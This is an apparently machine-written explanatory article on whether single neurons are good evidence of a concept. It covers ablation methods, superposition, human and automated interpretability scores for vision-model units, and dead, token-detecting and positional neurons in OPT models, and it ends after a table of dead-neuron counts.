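# Single neurons as evidence: what scale and data change inside a model, and whether removing neurons removes a concept

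## What a neuron is and how its role is tested

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing a list of numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers by learned weights and then applies a simple function, the nonlinearity, to each result separately. A neuron is one coordinate of the layer's output after the nonlinearity, and its activation is the value of that coordinate for a given input. Some researchers compare neurons across models of different sizes, or models trained on different data, to see how size and data change what a model represents. Others look for the neurons tied to something unwanted, such as toxic language or nudity in generated images, and switch them off.

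Both uses of single neurons as evidence go back to *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit, since known as the sentiment neuron, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together. Radford and colleagues attributed such features to sufficient capacity, data and computing time. When they fixed the unit's value at +1 or −1 while the network wrote, the reviews came out correspondingly positive or negative, though the negative ones sometimes contained a positive sentence.

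### How a neuron acts on the output

Most of the language-model neurons in later studies are in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, also called feed-forward layers) process each token separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) puts the MLP layers' share of a model's parameters at about two thirds.

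The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons. Leaving out constant terms, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $k_i$ the weights through which neuron $i$ reads it, $f$ the nonlinearity, $m_i$ the activation and $v_i$ the neuron's output vector. Training fixes $k_i$ and $v_i$, and only $m_i$ changes from one input to the next. So a neuron can do just one thing: push the residual stream along a fixed direction, by more or by less. The 12-layer version of GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer, which makes about 36,000 such directions. (Newer models such as Llama compute $m_i$ with a second set of reading weights, but the sum stays the same.)

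Suppose a layer has three neurons and the residual stream holds two numbers, $x = (1, 1)$. Let $f$ be ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

| Neuron | $k_i$ | $x \cdot k_i$ | Activation $m_i$ | $v_i$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | (−1, 2) | (0, 0) |

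The layer adds (3, 1), and the stream becomes (4, 2). If the first number is the score of the word "is" and the second is the score of "are", the model outputs "is".

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with a constant to see what the model loses. The constant is 0 in zero ablation and the neuron's average over a reference set of inputs in mean ablation. For example, if neuron 1 averages 2 and neuron 3 averages 1, mean ablation sets them to 2 and 1.

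| Change | Stream after the layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | is |
| Neuron 1 to zero | (1, 2) | are |
| Neuron 1 to its mean | (3, 2) | is |
| Neuron 3 to zero | (4, 2) | is |
| Neuron 3 to its mean | (3, 4) | are |

The two methods give opposite results for both neurons. Zeroing neuron 1 removes its whole contribution, including the part it adds on almost any text. Mean ablation removes only the excess over its average, 1 out of 3, and the answer stays the same. Neuron 3 is inactive on this input, so zeroing it does nothing, while setting it to its mean adds a contribution that was not there before. Mean ablation tests whether the neuron's response to this particular input matters, while zero ablation tests what the model does without the neuron but may give later layers values that were rare in training.

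The gap between zero and mean ablation is often smaller in real models than in this toy example. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.05% to 49.71% with mean ablation, 48.03% with zero ablation, and 26.10% when activations from random tokens were substituted. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results because most attention neurons have activations centred on zero. This agreement need not carry over to MLP neurons, where the nonlinearity favours positive values. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the two methods on MLP neurons in five models. In their main setting, accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.80 to 0.86, close enough that the choice of method did not change their conclusions.

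### Why a single coordinate can carry meaning

A vector's coordinates are not special in themselves. Rotating the residual stream and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it leaves the model's behavior unchanged, even though every coordinate now holds something different. This doesn't work inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The results differ, so the choice of axes affects what the layer computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and mostly reserves the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

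Neurons often respond to several unrelated features, where a feature is a recognisable property of the input, such as being Python code. These neurons are called polysemantic, while those that respond to only one feature are called monosemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.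 Storing features this way causes interference, since an active feature also looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and the nonlinearity can filter out small traces.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways they can arise without it. In the simplest, two features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, so each neuron responds to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

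Under superposition, zeroing a neuron to remove a concept damages the other features that share that neuron, and leaves the concept partly encoded in the remaining neurons. Superposition also suggests that features should overlap less in a model with more neurons, unless the larger model also represents more features.

### Firing on a concept and mattering for it

When a neuron fires on a concept, that is correlational evidence of its role. Researchers collect this evidence by scoring every neuron on labelled examples, or by training a small classifier on the activations of a few neurons (a sparse probe). To test the role by intervention, they change the neuron's activation and observe the model's behaviour. They can ablate the neuron, hold it at a chosen value, or dampen it by a factor that depends on its score.

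The sentiment neuron is nearly enough on its own to classify sentiment, but a classifier does about as well without it because other units carry the same information. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the neuron from the sentiment classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier on the other 4,095 units. Accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film-review sentences, and fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on the longer IMDB reviews. They did not remove the neuron from the language model itself, so their result concerns where a classifier can read sentiment. It does not contradict the finding that holding the neuron fixed steers the text.

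Researchers studying image classifiers had a similar dispute. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that a unit's selectivity for one class of image is a poor predictor of how much the network's performance drops when that unit is removed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that ablating one unit tends to do significant damage on a subset of classes, which overall accuracy hides, and that selectivity predicts this damage reasonably well. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggested that the findings could conflict because the studies relied on ablating one unit at a time, which lets redundant units compensate for the missing one. The practical lesson is to measure the loss on the concept in question and to remove neurons in groups.

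Removing enough neurons of any kind harms a model. Removing a random half of Mistral's attention neurons lowered its score by ten points or more. A drop in toxicity after removing 500 "toxicity neurons" therefore means little until it is compared with the effect of removing 500 random ones. Li and Subramani include this control in their measure of necessity. They ablate the chosen neurons, then an equally large random set of other neurons, and count only the difference between the two losses.

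Correlational claims also need random controls. Geva and colleagues gave graduate students the 30 tokens that each sampled output vector promotes most and asked them to find common themes. In GPT-2, the students tied 37% of the tokens to some concept, but they also did so for 16% of the tokens from random vectors. Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 random units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. This shows that sentiment information is widely spread, but because it compares 100 units with one, it is weaker evidence about whether the neuron is unusual.

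### Why neurons, when sparse autoencoders exist

Because so many neurons are polysemantic, much of the field has turned to sparse autoencoders, which are added networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. The rewriting is approximate and leaves an unexplained remainder, and a feature may split into narrower ones. Each layer of each model also needs its own autoencoder, and Li and Subramani counted 108 still to train for just four of their models. That is a lot of training for anyone comparing many model sizes or stages of training, and differences between two autoencoders could be mistaken for differences between two models. Neurons are already part of the model, so studying them doesn't require training an extra network.

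Whether neurons are a worse unit of analysis is an empirical question, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Their task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should score "have" above "has". They estimated from gradients how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the two scores, kept the top-ranked neurons as the "circuit" for the task, and mean-ablated the rest. They then computed

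$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average score difference, $C$ the circuit alone, $M$ the intact model and $\varnothing$ the model with every candidate unit ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full effect. In a second test, which they call completeness, they ablated the circuit and kept everything else, and there the same ratio should be 0. About 200 MLP neurons came close to perfect on both, and circuits of autoencoder features were no sparser.

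Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than autoencoders partly because they used the wrong coordinates. They used the MLP output, which is the sum of the layer's output vectors and has no nonlinearity acting on its coordinates. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built on activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built on outputs, as expected from the privileged-basis argument. The remaining gap to autoencoders closed when they replaced integrated gradients, the standard attribution method, with relevance patching, which also needs one backward pass instead of ten. Activations had the same advantage over outputs in two Gemma 2 models. On 50 questions of the type "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 of the chat-tuned Llama changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

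Agreement in four sentence templates is a very uniform task, however. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of neurons by attribution. They defined the task's circuit as the neurons selected in at least half of the examples. This circuit covered a median of only 3.9% or 4.5% of the neurons selected for an individual example, depending on the attribution method. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP layers, it covered 88.6% or 78.4%.

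The neurons were far more specific to their task than heads or layers were. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 or 26.8 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, compared with 0.7 or 5.4 points for heads and layers. The exception was a task where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. Ablating the shared neurons there left accuracy unchanged. The neurons common to a concept may well be the right ones to remove, but most of the neurons that any one example uses will remain.

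Autoencoder features had the same trade-off. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons, which seems to contradict Arora and colleagues. Part of this difference comes from the selection rule, which applied the 10% cut to all neurons but only to the features that received a score on a given example. Still, ablating the feature circuits did as much damage as ablating the neuron circuits, so autoencoders still have some advantage in compactness.

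### Three things called scale

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the variety of the training data. These usually grow together, and models from different developers tend to differ in all three, so a difference between the neurons of two such models can't be attributed to any one of them. More parameters generally give a model more neurons for representing features, while more varied data increases the number of features that must share those neurons.

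Some model families allow a cleaner comparison of sizes because all their models are trained on the same data. Gurnee and colleagues used seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on a text collection called the Pile. Checkpoints saved during a single training run allow a comparison across token counts at a fixed size. Li and Subramani compared checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B and found that examples of a task shared the most circuit units within the first 32 billion tokens, and fewer as training went on.

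Variety is the hardest of the three to isolate. The sentiment network's accuracy on Yelp reviews of businesses levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to limited variety in the training text, since product reviews contain little about hospitality, location or atmosphere, and the network did not appear to be sensitive to such concepts.

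## Vision models: do larger models and datasets give clearer units?

If networks superpose features because they have too few neurons, a larger network should do it less, and each of its neurons should be easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea on image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They also had reason to expect more data to help, because models trained on larger datasets make decisions closer to human judgements, perhaps by relying on features that people use too. Neither more parameters nor more data helped. People found the units of the newest models no easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, a network then almost ten years old.

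Studies of vision models usually call neurons "units". Most of the models here are convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same sets of weights at every position in the image. Each set produces a grid of values, called a channel. Zimmermann and colleagues treated a channel as one unit and used the average of its values as the unit's activation.

### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, had already given some support to the hope that more data might give clearer neurons. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described CLIP neurons that respond to one idea in several forms. The best known responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Others respond to emotions, regions of the world or styles of art. OpenAI reported that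 most neurons in one version of CLIP were "readily interpretable".

The researchers based that judgement on their own inspection of the images that activate each neuron most. They also found limits to what single neurons explain. CLIP can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron, and the ability did not seem to break down neatly into neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city". Neurons that respond to an idea in any form also make CLIP easy to fool. One neuron responds both to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs, and the team made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing that neuron to fire.

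Later work found that single neurons in CLIP often combine unrelated concepts. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measured how each MLP neuron affects the output through the later attention layers. Each neuron's effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images and pointed in roughly one direction. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so the researchers could translate that direction into a short list of phrases. One neuron's list included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. They then used such overlaps to generate pictures that CLIP misclassifies, which is evidence that the overlaps are real and not a product of the translation.

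The two studies used different architectures, a convolutional network and a transformer, and different kinds of evidence. Goh and colleagues mainly asked what activates a neuron, while Gandelsman and colleagues asked how a neuron affects the output. So the studies don't show how clear CLIP's neurons are overall, or whether they are clearer than those of a model trained on less data. That comparison requires giving both models the same test.

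### Asking people to predict a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose nine models that differ in size, design, training data and robustness. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and LAION is a much larger collection of images with captions.

| What varies | Models | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Size | GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) up to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) | Architecture and training method |
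| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 | Partly architecture |
| Type of layer | ViT-B (a transformer) and ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | Several design details |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B (about 1 million ImageNet images), and their CLIP versions (400 million LAION samples) | Training task |
| Robustness | ResNet-50, and a version that resists small changes designed to fool it | Training method |

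The researchers drew 84 random units from each model, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it, so that the wide later layers would not dominate the sample. For each unit, they ranked the ImageNet training images by how strongly each image activated it. The test used images from both ends of this ranking.

In each trial, a participant sees 18 reference images, nine that activate the unit strongly and nine from the low end of the activation ranking. Two new images, called queries, appear between the two sets, one from each end of the ranking. The participant picks the query that goes with the strongly activating set, so guessing is correct 50% of the time. In a second condition, the references are synthetic images, which the researchers made by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to raise or lower the activation.

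Suppose a unit detects feathers. The nine photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, and the nine that activate it least might show cars and kitchens. If the queries are a parrot and a lorry, almost anyone will correctly match the parrot to the birds, even if they think the unit detects beaks or background greenery. If the queries were a feathered hat and a plucked chicken, only someone who had identified feathers could answer reliably. The main experiment used the most extreme images as queries, so its trials were usually more like the parrot and the lorry.

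Thirty people saw each unit. If 24 answered correctly, the unit scored 0.8. If people either recognise the pattern or guess, a score of 0.8 means they recognised it 60% of the time and guessed right on half of the rest.

Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from more than 1,900 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They discarded responses from people who failed obvious check questions, answered too fast or took part twice, and based their results on the remaining 76,000.

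### No gain from size or data

With natural photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, but people did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, than on GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no relation to how well people understood the units. With synthetic references, people did worse on every model tested, and their scores tended to be lower for more accurate models.

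More data did not raise the average either, but it changed which layers had the clearer units. In the two CLIP models, units in later layers scored higher than units in earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained only on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that large datasets might make later layers clearer at the expense of earlier ones. This fits OpenAI's work on CLIP's multimodal neurons, which found abstract concepts in the highest layers.

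However, the comparison varies the training task as well as the amount of data. An ImageNet classifier learns to choose from a fixed list of classes, while CLIP learns to match images with captions. Captions mention people, places, moods and other things that ImageNet labels leave out, so the different task could explain the clearer units in later layers as well as the extra images could.

The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units. The queries in the main experiment came from roughly the top and bottom 200 of more than a million images. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the researchers repeated the experiment with queries from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, but people's scores fell sharply, and almost to chance with synthetic references. Scores dropped further when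 the queries came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

People could therefore often recognise what activates a unit most, but knew much less about how it responds to other images. A polysemantic unit could easily pass the main test. For example, if it responds very strongly to feathers and somewhat less to car wheels, its top images will all show feathers, and wheels will appear only further down the ranking.

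### What nine models can and cannot rule out

The nine models cover a narrow range of sizes by today's standards. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million parameters, 13 times as many as the smallest, while the largest vision models have billions. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged leaving out the largest vision model of the time, whose weights were not public, but they thought it was unlikely to give a different result, given the trend.

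Architecture changed along with size in most of the comparisons. Years of changes in design and training separate GoogLeNet from ConvNeXt-B, and any of them could have made units less clear and cancelled out a benefit from size. The comparison between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 is cleaner because WideResNet-50 is ResNet-50 with wider layers, which should make units clearer according to the superposition argument. People understood the two models' units about equally well, but this is only one pair of models.

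The experiment was also too small to detect modest differences. The researchers chose the number of units to detect a gap of 10 percentage points between two models, the smallest they considered practically relevant. In their pilot study, the standard deviation of scores across units was 15 points. With that spread and 84 units per model, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way.

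An average over random units can also hide a growing minority of clear ones. Suppose 5% of a model's units are very clear and score 0.98, while the rest score 0.79. Doubling the share of clear units to 10% would raise the average by only one point, and a sample of 84 units would contain about eight clear units instead of four. Even if the share stays the same, a larger model has more clear units in total because it has more units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports such a split in vision models with up to 5 billion parameters, where neurons that recur across separately trained models become clearer with size while the rest become less clear.

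### Replacing people with a score

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet with human participants would cost about $25,000, so a larger comparison needed a cheaper method. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) kept the same task but replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that predicts how similar two images look to people.

Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two queries, and $s(q, E)$ the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

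$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\big[\,\big(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)\big) - \big(s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)\big)\,\big]\Big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the researchers fitted to 5% of the units with human scores. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

In the feather example, suppose the parrot has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the lorry has 0.2 and 0.4. The expression in square brackets is then 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. If $\alpha$ were 4, $p$ would be $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88. If both queries resembled both sets equally, $p$ would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

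Across units, the score's correlation with people's scores was 0.80, close to the 0.82 that the researchers estimated as the ceiling, given the noise in 30 human answers per unit. They also tested the score on new units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, giving 236 new participants the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, at close to the predicted rates.

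A follow-up analysis covered more than 70 million units in 835 models, and GoogLeNet again scored highest. The model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, so many of these models differ by less than the original experiment could have detected. The CLIP version of ResNet-50 ranked above the ordinary version, but the CLIP version of ViT-B ranked below its ordinary version, so the effect of CLIP training depended on the architecture. These mixed results give little support to the idea that more data generally makes units clearer.

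The larger sample partly addresses the worry about averages. In every model, the clearest 5% of units scored roughly 0.95 or higher. Models differed mainly at the lower end. In those with the most varied units, the scores formed two groups, one of them only slightly above 0.5, so the images revealed almost nothing about the units in that group. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that a subset of unreadable units could explain most of the difference between models. This leaves open how the number of clear units grows as a model gets larger.

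More accurate models had less clear units on average, with a correlation of about −0.5. But a more accurate model can have units that are almost as clear. One version of ResNet-50 reached 81% accuracy with an average clarity score of 0.901, compared with 69% and 0.908 for GoogLeNet. Accuracy is also only a rough proxy for size, since it depends on the training data and method too.

### Does extra width help?

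Comparing layers within a network tests the superposition argument more directly, because layers with more units should have fewer features sharing each one. Zimmermann and colleagues grouped convolutional and linear layers into five bins by their width relative to the rest of the network. Average scores rose with width, with a correlation of 0.94 across the bins. But binning hides most of the variation between layers, and across individual layers the correlation was only 0.26, so width accounted for about 7% of the differences in clarity. Wider layers also tend to come later in convolutional networks, and later layers generally scored higher, so depth may explain part of this small effect.

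Sparse autoencoders are another way to give features more units. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.854, autoencoders with ten times as many units scored up to 0.922. They improved little on a GoogLeNet layer that already averaged 0.91. The superposition argument predicts the ResNet-50 result, but autoencoder training explicitly rewards using few features at a time. The lack of such a reward in ordinary training may be why a larger model does not use its additional units in the same way.

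Some of the low scores may also reflect which units the researchers chose. Their units from CLIP ViT-B included coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which, unlike activations, do not form a privileged basis. Most units in the convolutional networks feed individually into a nonlinearity, which may have given those networks an advantage over transformers in both studies.

### Clarity falls during training

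Zimmermann and colleagues also used the automated score to track a ResNet-50 during training, scoring its units after each of 100 epochs, or passes through ImageNet. The average score was above chance even before training, because many units responded to colour. It jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mostly because later layers improved, and then declined for the rest of training while accuracy rose. A model's units can therefore become less clear even when its number of parameters stays the same.

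The researchers tentatively suggest that the network starts with simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, because these are the quickest to learn and already help a little. For example, a blue image is more likely to show a fish. Further training would then replace these with more complex features that people find harder to recognise. The units whose scores fell most fit this explanation. After the first epoch, the images that activated them most strongly shared an obvious visual property, but by the end of training the common theme was less clear.

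If this explanation is right, a low score does not necessarily mean superposition, because a unit can respond to exactly one feature that is hard for people to spot in nine photographs. The automated version may also underrate units like the Spider-Man neuron, whose strongest images can include photographs, drawings and printed words that look nothing alike. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses one automated score for how easily people can see the common theme in a unit's examples and another for whether the examples contain several distinct meanings. Zimmermann and his co-authors measured something closer to the first. Their results are good evidence that looking at a unit's top images does not become more informative as vision models improve, but weaker evidence about whether larger models use less superposition.

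Clarity might also fall as models get stronger and then recover. The forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* discusses a curve proposed by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in which simple models have understandable features, stronger ones have confusing features, and still stronger ones have crisp concepts. If that is correct, the 835 classifiers could be on the side of the valley where clarity is still falling, and only much stronger vision models would show the recovery. In the same post, Neel Nanda doubts that the valley exists for language models, where single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones.

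## OPT models: unused neurons and word detectors as size grows

OPT is a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. Its models were trained on the same text and, with one exception, share the same basic design, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than most of the vision comparisons did. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) compared MLP neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Larger models had more neurons that respond to a single word, as the superposition argument would suggest. They also had more neurons that never responded to anything.

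Because OPT uses ReLU, its inactive neurons output exactly zero, so any neuron with a nonzero output can be counted as active without choosing a threshold. Voita and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron was active on each token, so a faint response counts as much as a strong one. They loaded the model one layer at a time, which let them run even the 66B model on a single GPU.

### Neurons that never fire

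Voita and colleagues call a neuron dead if it stays at zero on every token of a large and varied sample. Their sample had over 20 million tokens, including encyclopedia articles, Reddit comments, code, mathematics problems, legal texts and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons fired less often. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network.

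Voita and colleagues explain this by the ratio of concepts to neurons. Early layers mostly represent a limited number of shallow patterns, such as words and short phrases. Later layers represent finer differences in meaning, which far outnumber the neurons available. Suppose an early layer has 5,000 patterns to represent. The 125M model has 3,072 neurons per layer, so some patterns must share neurons. The 66B model has 36,864, enough to give every pattern its own neuron and leave over 30,000 unused. If a later layer has a million concepts to represent, concepts must share neurons in both models.

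A silent neuron might instead detect a pattern too rare to appear in the sample. If the tokens were independent draws, silence on 20 million of them would show only that the neuron probably fires less than once in 6.7 million tokens. OPT's training text has 180 billion tokens, so the neuron could still have fired on up to 27,000 of them. Voita and colleagues accept this possibility and argue that it would support their explanation, since a neuron for one very rare pattern is also a dedicated neuron. The difference still matters when deleting neurons, because removing a rare-pattern detector could leave the model unable to recognize that pattern, whereas removing a truly dead neuron is harmless.

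### Detectors for single words

If early layers have neurons to spare, many of their living neurons should be specialised. To find such neurons, Voita and colleagues first picked those for which five or fewer tokens account for at least 95% of activations. They then applied two criteria:

- The neuron covers a token if it fires at least 95% of the times that token appears.
- The covered tokens must together account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.

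A neuron that meets both criteria is a token detector. One in layer 5 of the 66B model detects four forms of "weather", which differ in capitalisation and in whether they start with a space. The counts below are invented to illustrate the criteria.

| Token | Appearances | Activations | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| weather, after a space | 1,000 | 990 | Yes (99%) |
| Weather, after a space | 100 | 97 | Yes (97%) |
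| weather, no space | 40 | 39 | Yes (97.5%) |
| Weather, no space | 20 | 20 | Yes (100%) |
| All other tokens | Millions | 24 | No |

The four covered tokens account for 1,146 of 1,170 activations, or 98%, so the neuron qualifies. Now suppose it also fired on 300 of 2,000 appearances of "climate". That is only 15%, so "climate" is not covered, and the covered tokens' share falls to 78%. The neuron no longer qualifies. (The counts leave out the marker that opens each text, because many neurons fire mostly on that.)

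This test is stricter than the one for vision units. A unit that responds strongly to feathers and weakly to wheels could pass the vision test. But the criteria here find only very simple neurons. For example, a neuron that fires on "weather" only in sentences about sailing would fail the first criterion.

The 66B model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million MLP neurons. Larger models had more token detectors, but this could be just because they have more neurons; the 66B model has 64 times as many as the 125M model. Better evidence comes from the neurons in the first half of each network, excluding those that never activated. In larger models, fewer tokens accounted for 95% of a neuron's activations, and for a substantial share of neurons in the largest models, one to five tokens were enough.

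The detectors in different layers mostly respond to different tokens. No layer of the 66B model detected more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detected over 10,000. Voita and colleagues found the same trends for sequences of three tokens, with a sharp jump in the number of detected sequences at 30 billion parameters.

Each detector adds an output vector to the residual stream. Comparing this vector with the directions that the model uses to score possible next tokens shows which tokens the detector makes more or less likely. The "weather" neuron raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. A "school" neuron raises "district" and lowers "school". Over 80% of token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them, compared with roughly half expected for random vectors.

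This makes sense because the residual stream at each position starts as a representation of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. Earlier work had suggested that later additions to the stream obscure the current token, whereas these neurons appear to remove it directly. But the evidence comes only from the weights, and Voita and colleagues did not ablate the detectors. Almost sixty layers follow the "weather" neuron, and they could still change its effect on the output.

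### Neurons that track position

Some neurons fire only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text is about. To find neurons that depend on position, Voita and colleagues ran the models on texts of 2,048 tokens and calculated the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

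Here $T$ is 2,048, $f_p$ is how often the neuron is active at position $p$, and $f$ is how often it is active overall. A neuron that fires half the time at every position scores 0. With natural logarithms, a neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69, and one that fires 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second scores 0.02. Voita and colleagues counted neurons above 0.05 as positional.

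In models smaller than 6.7B, the most common positional neurons are oscillating ones, which switch on and off as the position increases. Ten of them in the second layer of the 125M model have similar patterns, each shifted from the last, and together they cover every position. The larger models have no oscillating neurons. Many of their positional neurons respond to broad ranges, for example firing only before a certain position, and from 13B to 66B the patterns become less clear-cut.

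The ratio of concepts to neurons does not explain this change, because a larger model has more neurons available to mark positions. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on absolute position and more on something meaningful in the text. Alternatively, larger models could spread information about position over many neurons, none of which scores above 0.05 alone. Testing one neuron at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

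### The 350M exception

The 350M model has positional neurons but no dead ones, and its neurons do not specialise in a few tokens as those of the other models do. Voita and colleagues suggest that the placement of LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard range, explains this. The 350M model applies it after each attention and MLP layer, while the other models apply it before. This is plausible, but they did not check it by training a 350M model with the usual placement. If they are right, a small design choice can matter more than a large change in size, which is a reason for caution when comparing neurons across model families.

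### Models without exact zeros

Most recent language models have replaced ReLU with smoother functions, often SiLU, defined as $x/(1+e^{-x})$. SiLU turns −5 into −0.03 and −1 into −0.27, so negative inputs give small but nonzero outputs. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained two 1.5B models that differed only in this function. An average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active on a token in the ReLU model, compared with all 5,632 in the SiLU model. Many SiLU outputs are still tiny, however. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) reports that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU in LLaMA-2 are negative. Researchers looking for dead neurons in a SiLU model must therefore decide how small an output counts as inactive.

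In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) looked for dead neurons in the first, middle and last layers of several models. They counted a neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, except in OPT models, where it always had to be exactly zero.

| Model | Nonlinearity | Dead neurons in first layer |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% |
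| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% |
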